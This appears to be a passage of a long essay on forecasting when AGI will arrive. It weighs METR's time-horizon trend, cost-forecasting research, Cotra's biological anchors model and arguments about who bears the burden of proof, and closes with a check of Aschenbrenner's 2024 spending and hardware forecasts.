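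The yearly shocks are harder to estimate. The horizons of GPT-2, GPT-4, the best model of December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 give a K of about 0.9, so in a typical year the horizon ends up too high or too low by a factor of about 2.5. This estimate rests on only three intervals, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster trends are also noisier, and their fitted relationship predicts a K of about 1.1 for a trend this fast. METR's line therefore seems about as noisy as a cost trend of the same speed would be, if the relationship holds beyond the range of their data. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology they studied, fell by a bit more than half each year, whereas METR's horizon has roughly quadrupled each year.

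With a K of 0.9, the typical error in the date is about a year for month-long tasks and about a year and a half for year-long tasks. That gives month-long tasks roughly a two-in-three chance of arriving between late 2026 and late 2028. Even this range is too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond found that unusually fast or slow progress in one year tends to carry over into the next. This about doubles the squared errors and so widens the range by another 40%.

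Most of this uncertainty would remain even if METR had a much longer record. With 33 years of data, the typical error in the forecast for year-long tasks would only fall from 17 months to 15. If AI behaves like the technologies in the study, skeptics' objection that the trendline is short is therefore fairly weak against forecasts of the next few years. It is stronger against forecasts based only on the fast growth since 2024, because with two years of data, the error in the slope matters more than future shocks for any forecast more than two years ahead.

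Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept improving as they used more years of data, up to 16. This favors METR's slower trend, fitted to models released since 2019, over the faster one, fitted to models released since 2024. A forecaster can still prefer the faster trend by arguing that reasoning models changed how AI progresses, but that is a claim about causes, and the past data for other technologies don't support it. Farmer and Lafond did find abrupt changes of trend in their data, but these weren't frequent enough to make forecasting useless.

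None of this helps with the last step of the trendline appeal, from month-long software tasks to AGI. A cost forecast needs no such step, because it is about the same quantity the forecaster has been measuring, such as dollars per watt.

### Outside views that disagree

An outside view also depends on the choice of reference class. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's remark that this choice involves both art and science. The choice is relatively easy for railways. Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of major projects and found that planners typically overestimate demand for rail by 51%, so the next planner knows roughly how much to lower a forecast. Nobody has a database of AGI projects, and people who substitute other reference classes get very different answers.

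Cole Wyeth's *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025) argues that the outside view doesn't justify expecting AGI before 2030. If AGI were that close, he says, interest rates should be very high, and they were not. People have also been wrongly predicting AGI since about the 1960s. He reads surveys of experts and skilled forecasters as pointing to dates nearer 2050. He suspects people favor METR's chart because it is the only outside view that supports an early date.

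Extending the trend didn't quite produce that date either. METR's original paper projected that AI would be able to do month-long tasks sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. Wyeth thinks that having an important new idea takes at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctorate, so he read the chart as pointing to human-level AI between 2030 and 2040. Advocates could get an earlier date by assuming that AI would speed up AI research, but he objected that this is "no longer a straight-lines-on-graphs argument". One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that the chart had moved him slightly toward a later date and that he had felt some relief on seeing it.

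Another reader accused Wyeth of a double standard for complaining that METR's line had too few points while citing the interest rate, a single number that responds to many things besides AI. Wyeth answered that he considered neither reliable and had only meant the interest rate as an example of a reasonable baseline. In 2026 he added "It looks like I was wrong!" to the top of the post, without saying which part was wrong. He may well have had the chart's later points in mind, because METR's horizon reached 12 hours much sooner than the original trend implied. His point that different outside views conflict doesn't depend on how quickly the line rose.

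Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, accepted trend extrapolation but chose a different trend, revenue, because no benchmark measures whether AI can do all the work that people do remotely. Americans earned about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that can be done from home. He estimated the worldwide figure at about $20 trillion, allowing for poorer countries having fewer such jobs. He then calculated how long Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would take to reach that much annual revenue. It would take seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing exponentially, but centuries if it kept adding the same number of dollars each quarter, as it roughly had since early 2023.

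He thought both answers were wrong. He argued that fast-growing industries usually slow down, citing internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. He therefore assumed that Nvidia's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling. His median estimate was that automating all remote work would take about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

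The slowdown Erdil expected hasn't come yet. According to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026), Nvidia's revenue rose 106% in a year. At that pace it would reach $20 trillion in about five and a half years, around the start of 2032, close to the date Erdil got in 2025 by assuming no slowdown. If growth begins to slow now in the way he expected, the date moves to the early 2040s. Revenue is also an odd measure of automation, because it measures how much companies spend on AI, not how much work they get from it. But Erdil is right that extrapolating trends doesn't in itself favor short timelines. Even with no slowdown, his trend leads to a date several years later than the dates people read from METR's chart.

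Hanania describes a similar divide. People who regard AI as a normal technology, as he does, prefer to look at market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Market prices are useful because traders lose money if they are wrong. But prices are weak evidence about AGI if most investors aren't thinking about it, as one of Wyeth's readers argued. Prices also depend partly on the trendlines, since investors were studying METR's chart for signs of how long the boom would last. And traders may know less about AI than the skeptics who cite calm interest rates or the advocates who cite soaring chip stocks.

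### Yudkowsky and Christiano on smooth progress

If reference classes can't settle the matter, a forecaster might try to understand what produces the trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the best-known researchers on the risks of advanced AI, argued about this in discussions published in late 2021. Their immediate subject was "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world.

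Christiano expected takeoff to be fairly gradual. He proposed testing this by whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that many companies compete to build valuable technology, so before anyone builds an AI with enormous effects, someone will probably build a slightly worse one with slightly smaller effects. On this view, trends are smooth because many people are working on improvements and take each one as soon as it becomes available, and a forecaster should expect the trends to continue unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

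Yudkowsky thought that this gave the lines too much authority. It is easy to find a smooth curve after the fact, when one can choose what to plot, but much harder to know beforehand which curve will matter. He also stressed that a smoothly changing quantity can have abrupt consequences. In a nuclear reactor, for example, adding uranium steadily raises the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Nothing dramatic happens while that number is below one, but just above one, the reaction sustains itself and grows. Someone who plotted only that number would see a smooth line, and would need to know the physics to predict the change at one.

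He made the same point about language models. Their error fell predictably, but researchers couldn't tell from this which new abilities to expect. The objection applies directly to Aschenbrenner's inference from effective compute to an expert-level researcher.

The two also disagreed about how to read the past. Yudkowsky kept returning to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, years before many people expected it. He thought this should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view. Christiano thought his view allowed for such jumps in small fields, where a rich company can suddenly put in far more effort than anyone before it, and he expected fewer of them where companies were already spending heavily. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because people can disagree afterward about whether companies were already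 spending heavily in a field.

Christiano's argument supplies a reason for the trend to continue, which advocates often leave out. It also implies that they should stop trusting the trend when effort stops growing or when the measured quantity no longer tracks what companies are trying to improve. Yudkowsky's argument, which may appeal to skeptics of trendlines, doesn't favor longer timelines. If the line is unreliable, AGI could come earlier or later than extrapolation would put it. Yudkowsky expected AI to be extremely dangerous and thought it might arrive suddenly, with little warning from any graph.

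### Moore's law and Wright's law

Technology forecasters face the same question in a simpler form. Moore's law describes costs as falling with time, as though progress happened by itself. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying aircraft, proposed a law with a cause in it. Costs fall with experience, which he measured by cumulative production, or the total number of units ever made:

cost = B × x^(−w)

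Here x is cumulative production, B is a constant, and w sets how quickly costs fall. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%.

Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave better forecasts than the other laws they tested, but Moore's law was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

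Wright's law and Moore's law behave so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out long before Nagy and colleagues confirmed that the rates in their data matched. As long as production keeps growing at the same rate, a forecaster can't tell from costs alone whether time or experience is responsible.

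Moore's law and Wright's law predict different costs when production stops growing. Suppose a factory has doubled its output every year for a long time, with costs falling 20% a year. Its total output to date is then about twice last year's output. If it now keeps making the same number of units as last year, the total will take two years to double, then four, then eight. Costs would still fall 20% a year under Moore's law, but under Wright's law they would fall 20% only each time the total doubles.

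For AI, the two laws have mostly agreed. Computing power, spending and the number of researchers have all grown quickly along with the models' abilities, so METR's straight line is compatible with progress that depends on time, on investment, or on both. A forecaster who extends the line in effect assumes that investment will keep growing too, so the limits Amodei mentions on his company's revenue growth matter for the forecast.

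Adding causes to a formula doesn't always improve it. Nagy and colleagues also tested a law that combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from their main comparison. Because time and cumulative production grew together, the data couldn't separate their effects on progress, and the formula's estimates of those effects were wrong.

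### Kannegieter's obstacles two years later

When Aschenbrenner's essay came out, Kannegieter made a causal argument against it, naming several obstacles that he thought more computing power alone would not remove. Language models couldn't reason about unfamiliar situations, good training data was running out, and nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He didn't consider any of these problems unsolvable, but thought they would take new ideas and more time.

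As evidence about reasoning, Kannegieter cited ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles meant to resist memorization. In July 2024 the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%, which he used to argue that models lacked something they would need for AI research. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The puzzles no longer support his argument, though one can still doubt that models reason as people do.

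Kannegieter was partly right. He wrote that scale would not lead to AGI in three years "without additional innovation", and the largest gains since then did involve an innovation, reasoning models. OpenAI released its first one about six weeks after his article. Aschenbrenner had counted on something like this, which he called unhobbling. Kannegieter had dismissed it as hopeful speculation, arguing that tools or more time would not help a model that lacked the judgment to use them. He identified a real limit of the models of 2024 but could not tell how long it would last, which is a common weakness of arguments based on current obstacles.

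The shortage of data is still unresolved. Kannegieter cited an estimate that high-quality public text might run out around 2028, which is still in the future. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs less human text but works best where a computer can check the answer. Kannegieter also argued that much human expertise is not written down, and that experts may be unable to explain it. That problem seems harder to overcome than a shortage of text, and it may partly explain why models do better at programming than at work that depends on judgment.

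Unreliability is the most persistent obstacle. He compared an AI researcher that sometimes fabricates results, and then builds on them, to a self-driving car that is right only 90% of the time. Models have improved much since then, yet OpenAI's agents seem to reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes. Not every failure is a fabrication, but the practical difficulty he described remains, because someone has to find the mistakes before other work depends on them.

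### One wrong number in a causal model

The most ambitious causal forecast of AGI before the current boom was the 2020 "biological anchors" model by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, without relying on intuitions about how clever current models were.

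The first part of the model estimates how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using biology as a guide. One estimate comes from the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. Another comes from the computation all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. Other estimates, based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, mostly lie in between. Cotra weighted each estimate. The second part forecasts when someone could afford that much computation, given falling chip prices, growing budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was around 2050.

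Kokotajlo put this model on both of his lists because people had called it both an outside view and an inside view. Both labels are understandable, since the model has a causal structure, in which computation produces ability, but predicts a date by extending several trends.

In a review published in 2026, Scott Alexander concluded that much of the model had held up surprisingly well. Cotra had been right that more computation would produce more capable AI, and she had foreseen the boom in spending. He attributed the late date mainly to her estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, which is an improvement of about 30% a year. Later estimates, like those Aschenbrenner used, were closer to a threefold improvement each year.

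That difference compounds. After ten years, algorithms are about 14 times as efficient if they improve by 30% a year, and about 59,000 times if their efficiency triples every year. Suppose that in 2020 the required computation was 12 OOMs away, and that cheaper chips and larger budgets together added 0.3 OOMs a year. Algorithms improving by 30% a year add about 0.1 more, for a total of 0.4, so AI arrives after 30 years, in 2050. If their efficiency triples every year, they add about 0.5 instead, for a total of 0.8, and AI arrives after 15 years, in 2035. The inputs are simplified, but the example shows how a model can describe the causes correctly and still be wrong by 15 years.

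Cotra had some data on this number. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had estimated that the computation needed to match a well-known image-recognition model was halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate, partly because progress on one popular benchmark might be faster than progress toward transformative AI. Her reason was sensible, and critics of METR's chart recommend this kind of adjustment, but in this case following the trend would have brought her closer.

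Errors in her model were easier to trace because she had written down each assumption separately. Alexander could find the one that had failed and see how changing it would move the date. When METR's horizon ran ahead of its seven-month doubling trend, the chart didn't show why, and forecasters had to look elsewhere to find out whether the cause was reasoning models, higher spending, or AI helping with its own development.

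## Deciding who bears the burden of proof

Forecasters who use reference classes and causal models still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive, so arguments about trendlines often turn into arguments about which position should be the default and who has to prove otherwise. Advocates say that the trend has held for years and that anyone who expects it to break should explain why. Skeptics say that AGI within a few years is an extraordinary claim and that the people making it should provide the evidence.

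### What a burden of proof is

In *Burden of Proof*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1988) defined the term as the strength of argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Lawyers sum up the general rule as "He who asserts must prove." In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the defense only has to show that the prosecutor's case is weak. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person.

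The rule applies to everyone who makes a claim, including skeptics. If one person says that AGI will arrive by 2030 and another says that it won't, both have made forecasts and owe reasons for them. Someone who says only "you haven't shown that AGI will arrive by 2030" has made no forecast and needs only a reason for doubt. Skeptics often move from expressing this doubt to predicting that AGI won't arrive by 2030, and advocates often mistake the doubt for that prediction.

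A presumption is a claim that people accept until someone gives a reason not to. For example, courts may presume that a person missing for more than seven years is dead, unless there is evidence that the person is alive. In *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation*, Godden and Walton (2007) describe presumption as a status that a claim can have, which shifts the burden of proof in a discussion. Advocates of trusting trendlines give this status to the claim that the trend will continue when they ask skeptics why the trend should stop.

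The most obvious way to shift the burden unfairly is to treat a lack of disproof as proof. Walton describes a customer who says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's but has lost the receipt, and the owner has no record of it. She can't win by pointing out that the owner can't prove she never brought it in. It is the same mistake to argue that a trend will reach AGI because nobody has shown that it will stop, or that it won't reach AGI because nobody has shown that it will.

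A failed search can still be evidence that something isn't there, if the search would probably have found it. If the FBI investigates Bob thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a spy, he probably isn't one. Failing to find a bend in METR's line is weaker evidence that there isn't one, because the measurements are too imprecise to show a bend early.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, question how well the legal idea fits ordinary discussion. A court has to reach a decision, so it needs a threshold such as reasonable doubt. People discussing a claim often just want to adjust their confidence in it, and that confidence may not need to pass any particular level. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that the legal model, with some changes, is still useful outside court.

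Walton himself describes a contest without a fixed threshold. On the Canadian television program *The Great Debate*, the audience voted before and after two speakers argued, and the speaker who gained votes won. By that standard, an advocate who raised a room's average estimate of the probability of AGI by 2030 from 2% to 10% would win, although nearly everyone would still expect AGI to come later.

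### Alexander's demand

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander says what people should explain when they claim that AI will never reach some alarming level. If they have a model of AI progress, they should say how fast they expect data centers to grow and algorithms to improve, and where existing models, such as the AI Futures Project's, go wrong. If they have no model, they should explain why they don't use Lindy's law, under which a trend nobody understands should continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

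Alexander's question is reasonable, because some skeptics reject every detailed model as too speculative while relying on an unstated model of their own, in which progress stops soon. To answer him, they have to state that model. He also doesn't ask anyone to trust the AI companies, and he agrees that the best way to predict a trend is to understand its causes.

But he addresses the demand to people who say "never", and many skeptics claim only that AGI is unlikely in the next few years. These skeptics can also use Lindy's law. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since about 1956. Applied to those 70 years of failure, the law gives a median wait of another 70 years, with a 4% chance of AGI within three years and 12.5% within ten.

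These figures conflict with Alexander's only if a few more years of the trend would produce AGI, which is what the two sides disagree about. Advocates can fairly object that years are a poor measure of effort, since far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. But Lindy's law works no better when effort is measured in computing power. The amount used to train leading models has grown about threefold a year, so each year's amount is about twice everything used before. By that measure, the law gives a two-in-three chance of AGI within the next year, and would have given the same chance every year since about 2010. Anyone using the law has to choose a process and a unit, and choosing well requires the knowledge of AI that the law was supposed to replace.

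Alexander applies the law to another objection in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think that large language models cannot become AGI and that researchers need a new approach. The transformer, the design behind these models, appeared in 2017, so Lindy's law gives a median of nine more years until an equally important advance and a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

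This is a good reply to someone who thinks AGI is far off because it needs a new approach. It is weaker as a forecast of AGI, because the 25% is the chance of some advance of that size, which may not be the one AGI requires. If half of such advances would be enough, the chance falls to 12.5%. Companies would also need time to develop the new approach. Alexander expects this to go quickly because they already have the computing power, whereas the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up.

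### Karnofsky's starting probabilities

Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) examined the same issue for forecasts spanning several decades. Karnofsky was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked. He used "transformative AI" to mean roughly AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He had noticed that people often found forecasts of it too wild, as he once had.

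Karnofsky thinks this reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem unlikely. A founder who says her startup will be the next Google may have good arguments, but hardly any startups turn into Google. Her claim therefore starts with a low probability, which her evidence has to overcome. Karnofsky treats this starting probability as the burden of proof, so he tried several ways of estimating it for AI.

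One way to decide who bears the burden of proof is to imagine someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956, and who has since learned only how much effort people were putting in and whether they had succeeded. An Open Philanthropy report estimated that this person should give AGI an 8% chance by 2036 (range 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimates for transformative AI by the same dates were more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds. He thought the gap was small enough that evidence about AI itself could close it.

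Other starting points were less favorable. If this century is only one of thousands that could be the most important in history, its chance of being the one is tiny. Karnofsky argued that our time is unusual in many ways, but allowing for some of them still gave him a figure about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. He also took seriously the objection that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries. He answered that growth had sped up over the longer run of history, and that extending this acceleration leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

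Karnofsky also rejected the complaint that enthusiasts have always said AGI was imminent. According to a review he relied on, expectations were too high mainly between 1956 and 1973, and few experts afterward discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term. In an email published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he wrote that several of these analyses were mainly meant to rebut the idea of a "giant burden of proof".

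Karnofsky was defending forecasts for the whole century, so people who expect AGI within three years can't simply borrow his conclusion. He wrote that steady economic growth made him especially skeptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Spread evenly over 15 years, the 8% estimate also gives a starting probability of only about 0.5% a year, or a little under 2% for any three years. This is only a starting point because the estimate deliberately excludes everything people have learned about AI, including all the progress since 2021, but the sooner someone expects AGI, the stronger that evidence needs to be.

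### Evidence of four to one

Bayes' theorem shows how much evidence a given change of mind requires:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if AGI is near) / P(evidence if AGI is far)

The fraction measures how much better one view predicted the evidence than the other did. If both predicted it equally well, the fraction is 1 and nobody should change their mind.

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AGI is more than 15 years away, and five years later gives a 50% chance that it is less than 10 years away. Both forecasts concern the same date, and the chance of AGI before then has risen from 20% to 50%, which moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:1. The evidence from those five years must therefore have been about four times as likely if AGI arrives before that date as if it doesn't.

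Four to one is the minimum, because some of the original 20% presumably covered the five years that have passed without AGI. If that share was 4 percentage points, the remaining odds were 16 to 80, or 1 to 5, so the evidence had to favor the short view by five to one.

Evidence this strong isn't hard to imagine. Suppose people who expected AGI soon gave a 90% chance that the time horizon would grow as fast as it has, and people who expected AGI later gave 45%. The growth then favors the first group's view by two to one, and a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would make it four to one. But METR's chart and the Epoch index largely measure the same progress in the same models, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

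Some skeptics would also give the growth a much higher probability than 45%. Someone who always expected AI to improve quickly at software tasks with checkable answers, but to remain poor at work that requires judgment, has seen roughly what they predicted, so METR's line is hardly evidence about AGI for them. But a skeptic who expected language models to stall in 2024 should have changed their mind a good deal.

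The parable *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes the same point about money. A spokesperson for an investor named Bernie Bankman boasts of returns of 144% in two years, calls them an empirical fact, and treats doubts about the future as unscientific. But a fraud might also pay its early investors well to attract more, so the payments are weak evidence of whether the scheme is honest, however accurate the figures are.

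The starting probability matters as much as the evidence:

| Starting chance of AGI by some date | Chance after evidence of 4 to 1 | Evidence needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 49 to 1 |
| 8% | 26% | 12 to 1 |
| 20% | 50% | 4 to 1 |
| 40% | 73% | 1.5 to 1 |

Two people can therefore agree about how strong the evidence is and still end up at 8% and 73%. A skeptic whose estimate for a given date has risen only from 2% to 5% has treated the evidence as favoring AGI by about 2.6 to one, which isn't far from the four to one in the example. When people accuse each other of ignoring the evidence, they may actually disagree about their starting estimates.

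### Thorstad's demand for strong evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad places a heavy burden of proof on those who believe AI will improve its own intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low starting probability, and says it needs extraordinary evidence. He argues that showing such growth is possible, or offering a few suggestive considerations, is not enough.

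Thorstad gives several reasons for the low starting probability. One is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Moore's law continued between 1971 and 2014 even though semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, because companies spent so much more on it. Another reason is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times as fast. An AI that wrote code instantly might still have to wait for experiments to run or for someone to build a chip factory.

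He also warns against assuming that past acceleration will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

This argument is strong against advocates who expect each doubling to come faster than the last, or who expect superintelligence shortly after AI begins to automate research, but much weaker against extending METR's trendline over the next two years. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks in 2027 is a fairly ordinary claim,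 so a skeptic who cites him against it is wrong to demand extraordinary evidence.

Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis have responded by claiming less. *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a fair way to lighten a burden of proof, as long as people don't return to the strong version once the criticism dies down.

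Other skeptics say a trend is no evidence about the future unless someone can explain what causes it and why the cause will last. They point out that any growing company's sales would eventually exceed the world economy if the growth never slowed. That is a good reason to want an explanation before extending a trend for decades. But Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts worked reasonably well without one, so the requirement is too strict for forecasts of the next year or two. It becomes more reasonable with each further doubling a forecaster assumes.

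Advocates of extrapolating a trend can partly meet the burden of proof by naming its causes, such as growing investment, more computing power and new training methods. Both sides can then look at budgets, chip supplies and research results to judge whether those causes will last.

### From Moore's law to AGI

People arguing about AGI timelines have used Moore's law in 1995 as a test case. An advocate might say that the person who expected the trend to break had more to prove, or at least that it wasn't obvious who did. A skeptic might answer that a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, and that a forecaster could have used this physical limit to estimate roughly when the trend would end.

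Both are right about Moore's law. Thorstad reports that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is about 25 doublings in 50 years. Someone who trusted the trend in 1995 would have predicted well for decades. The physical limit was also real, but it was far off in 1995.

Now suppose the same person had added that computers become more intelligent in proportion to their transistors. That would mean computers became about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible, and he asks anyone who believes it to say what they mean by intelligence. The trend justified a presumption about the number of transistors, but however long it lasted, it gave no support to the claim about intelligence.

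The same distinction applies to METR's line. It is fair to presume that time horizons will grow over the next year roughly as they did over the last, and anyone who expects them to stop growing should explain why. But anyone who claims that a model with a month-long horizon is AGI has to argue for it, because nobody has seen the line reach AGI before and so there is no past pattern to extend.

The burden can shift without anyone noticing if the second claim is hidden in a question. In Walton's example, a member of parliament asks why the government has targeted his constituents with "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". A minister who replies that the government is retraining workers leaves the description unchallenged. Similarly, a skeptic who is asked "What will stop the trend toward AGI?" and answers "a shortage of data" has accepted that the trend leads to AGI. The skeptic would do better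 to ask first what the trend measures.

Such an exchange can make the advocate's case look much stronger than it is. Suppose the skeptic gives an 80% chance that the trend continues for two years, and a 30% chance that this would result in AGI if it happened. Together, these estimates imply a 24% chance of AGI from the trend. If the advocate refutes every reason for expecting a slowdown, the 80% becomes 100%, and the total rises only to 30%. Listeners may feel that the advocate has won, although nobody has discussed the 30% estimate, which matters far more.

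Skeptics can do something similar by saying "it will level off", which is a safe claim without a date or a level. Listeners can easily take it to mean "it will level off before AGI", which is a forecast and needs support.

A skeptic doesn't always have to supply a date, though. Walton repeats a warning from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who compared taking on an unnecessary burden of proof to an army leaving a fort it could have held and losing in the open field. The Wharton researchers did something like this when they added a curve of their own to their argument that existing forecasts were fragile, and critics have paid more attention to the curve. People who merely doubt the trendline appeal can limit themselves to criticizing it, but those who want others to believe that AGI is far away have to argue for that claim.

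*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate, shows two people sharing the burden of proof. Tsvi, the skeptic, asked what justifies inferring from AI's growing list of accomplishments that it will succeed at truly novel work. His opponent, who put the probability of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50%, had made an argument much like Aschenbrenner's comparison with schoolchildren: GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil, GPT-4 like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level.

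Tsvi answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn mainly from material that people produced. His opponent conceded that this defeated the argument as he had written it, and offered a better one based on causes. He said companies had already changed their training methods twice in ways that raised the ceiling on what models could do. Training on human ratings lets a model benefit from people's ability to recognize a good answer, which can exceed their ability to write one. Reinforcement learning relies even less on human examples. He expected more such changes.

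Someone at the debate objected that there may always be another weakness nobody has thought of yet. The advocate replied that researchers who fail to fix a weakness can try again. That is a good reason to expect them to succeed eventually, but it doesn't show that they will by 2029. Even so, the two had moved from a comparison with schoolchildren to specific claims about training methods, which later research can confirm or refute.

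### What "scoffed at" adds

Aschenbrenner rarely says outright that skeptics bear the burden of proof, but his wording places it on them. He writes that the people who saw progress coming "were scoffed at" and that the trends continued despite "naysayers". A reader who doubts his forecast for 2027 then seems to belong to a group that has already been wrong, and feels some pressure to explain why this time is different.

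Walton analyzes an old example of this move. A critic accuses a hunter of cruelty for killing harmless animals for sport, and the hunter asks why the critic eats meat. The critic now has to defend himself, although the hunter hasn't shown that hunting is acceptable or comparable to eating meat. Walton doesn't think such replies are always unfair. If a doctor's last ten diagnoses were wrong, it is sensible to ask for more evidence before accepting the next. Past errors by skeptics of deep learning are likewise relevant to how much to trust their next prediction.

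But "naysayers" covers people with very different doubts. Someone who said in 2020 that larger language models would stop improving was wrong about the trend. Someone who asks why five more orders of magnitude of effective compute should produce an AI researcher is questioning an inference that the trend has never tested. The error in the first doubt is no evidence against the second, even if the same person raised both.

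The word "scoffed" also makes ridicule look like a sign of being right, although people have laughed at many forecasts that turned out to be wrong, and those don't get retold as stories of foresight. Skeptics do something similar when they call a forecast hype or science fiction without giving an argument. Karnofsky looked for the argument behind the "too wild" reaction because he thought it might contain something worth answering. A reader who does the same with Aschenbrenner's remarks will find a claim about forecasting records that other people can check.

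### Preparing for AGI without expecting it

Advocates often add that the stakes are so high that people should act even if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. This can be a good argument for acting, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near. Walton imagines a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, because a mistake could kill someone, but that danger doesn't make the gun any more likely to be loaded.

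Precautions can therefore be sensible at probabilities far below 50%. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L should AGI arrive soon, it is worth taking when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of AGI arriving soon. Suppose that a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $50 billion of damage. The spending is worthwhile if p is above 2%, so officials who put the chance at 5% and officials who put it at 50% should both approve it. When Aschenbrenner asks people to take the possibility of AGI by 2027 "extremely seriously", he needs only this kind of argument, and it survives most of the objections to his graph.

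Such precautions don't show that AGI is probably near. Bodlović notes a difficulty in Walton's account, which is that evidence may no longer be able to overturn a presumption when the practical stakes are high enough. The same difficulty arises with seat belts. Drivers keep wearing them however good the evidence that a particular trip will be safe, but this doesn't mean they expect to crash. A government that prepares for early AGI may likewise doubt that it is coming.

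Karnofsky appeals to the stakes in a more limited way. He notes that no established field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive, and he argues that, given what might happen, people shouldn't ignore the subject until there is an expert consensus. He also distrusts any rule that dismisses every claim that "my cause is hugely important". Most such claims are false, but the rule would mislead people who really did live in the most important century. His argument supports examining the evidence, which may still turn out to be weak.

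The probability of early AGI matters most when preparing for it takes resources from something else. A researcher deciding whether to abandon a 15-year project needs to know whether the chance of AGI within ten years is closer to 5% or 50%. Tsvi entered the debate because he thought people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe were putting too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years, and too little into slower work. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still all support better security at AI companies, because it is useful on almost any timeline.

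## Comparing the forecasting records of trend followers and skeptics

Aschenbrenner's case rests partly on the track record of people who trusted the trendlines. Most of his own June 2024 forecasts about money and hardware have come true, or nearly so. His forecast that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job matters far more, but its deadline is not until the end of 2027.

### Aschenbrenner's forecasts of spending and hardware

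In June 2025 one reader compared the essay's numbers with public data. Aschenbrenner had given many of his figures only for 2024 and 2026, so the reader worked out the values for 2025 by assuming steady growth in between:

| | Expected for 2025 | Found in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI investment | $300 billion | About $320 billion at four companies, not all of it for AI |
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 chips | 100,000 to 150,000 chips |
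| AI chips shipped | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
| AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production | About 15% | 6–7% |
| AI's share of US electricity | 3% | 2.3–2.9%, including future capacity |
| A leading company's annual AI revenue | $10 billion | $13 billion |

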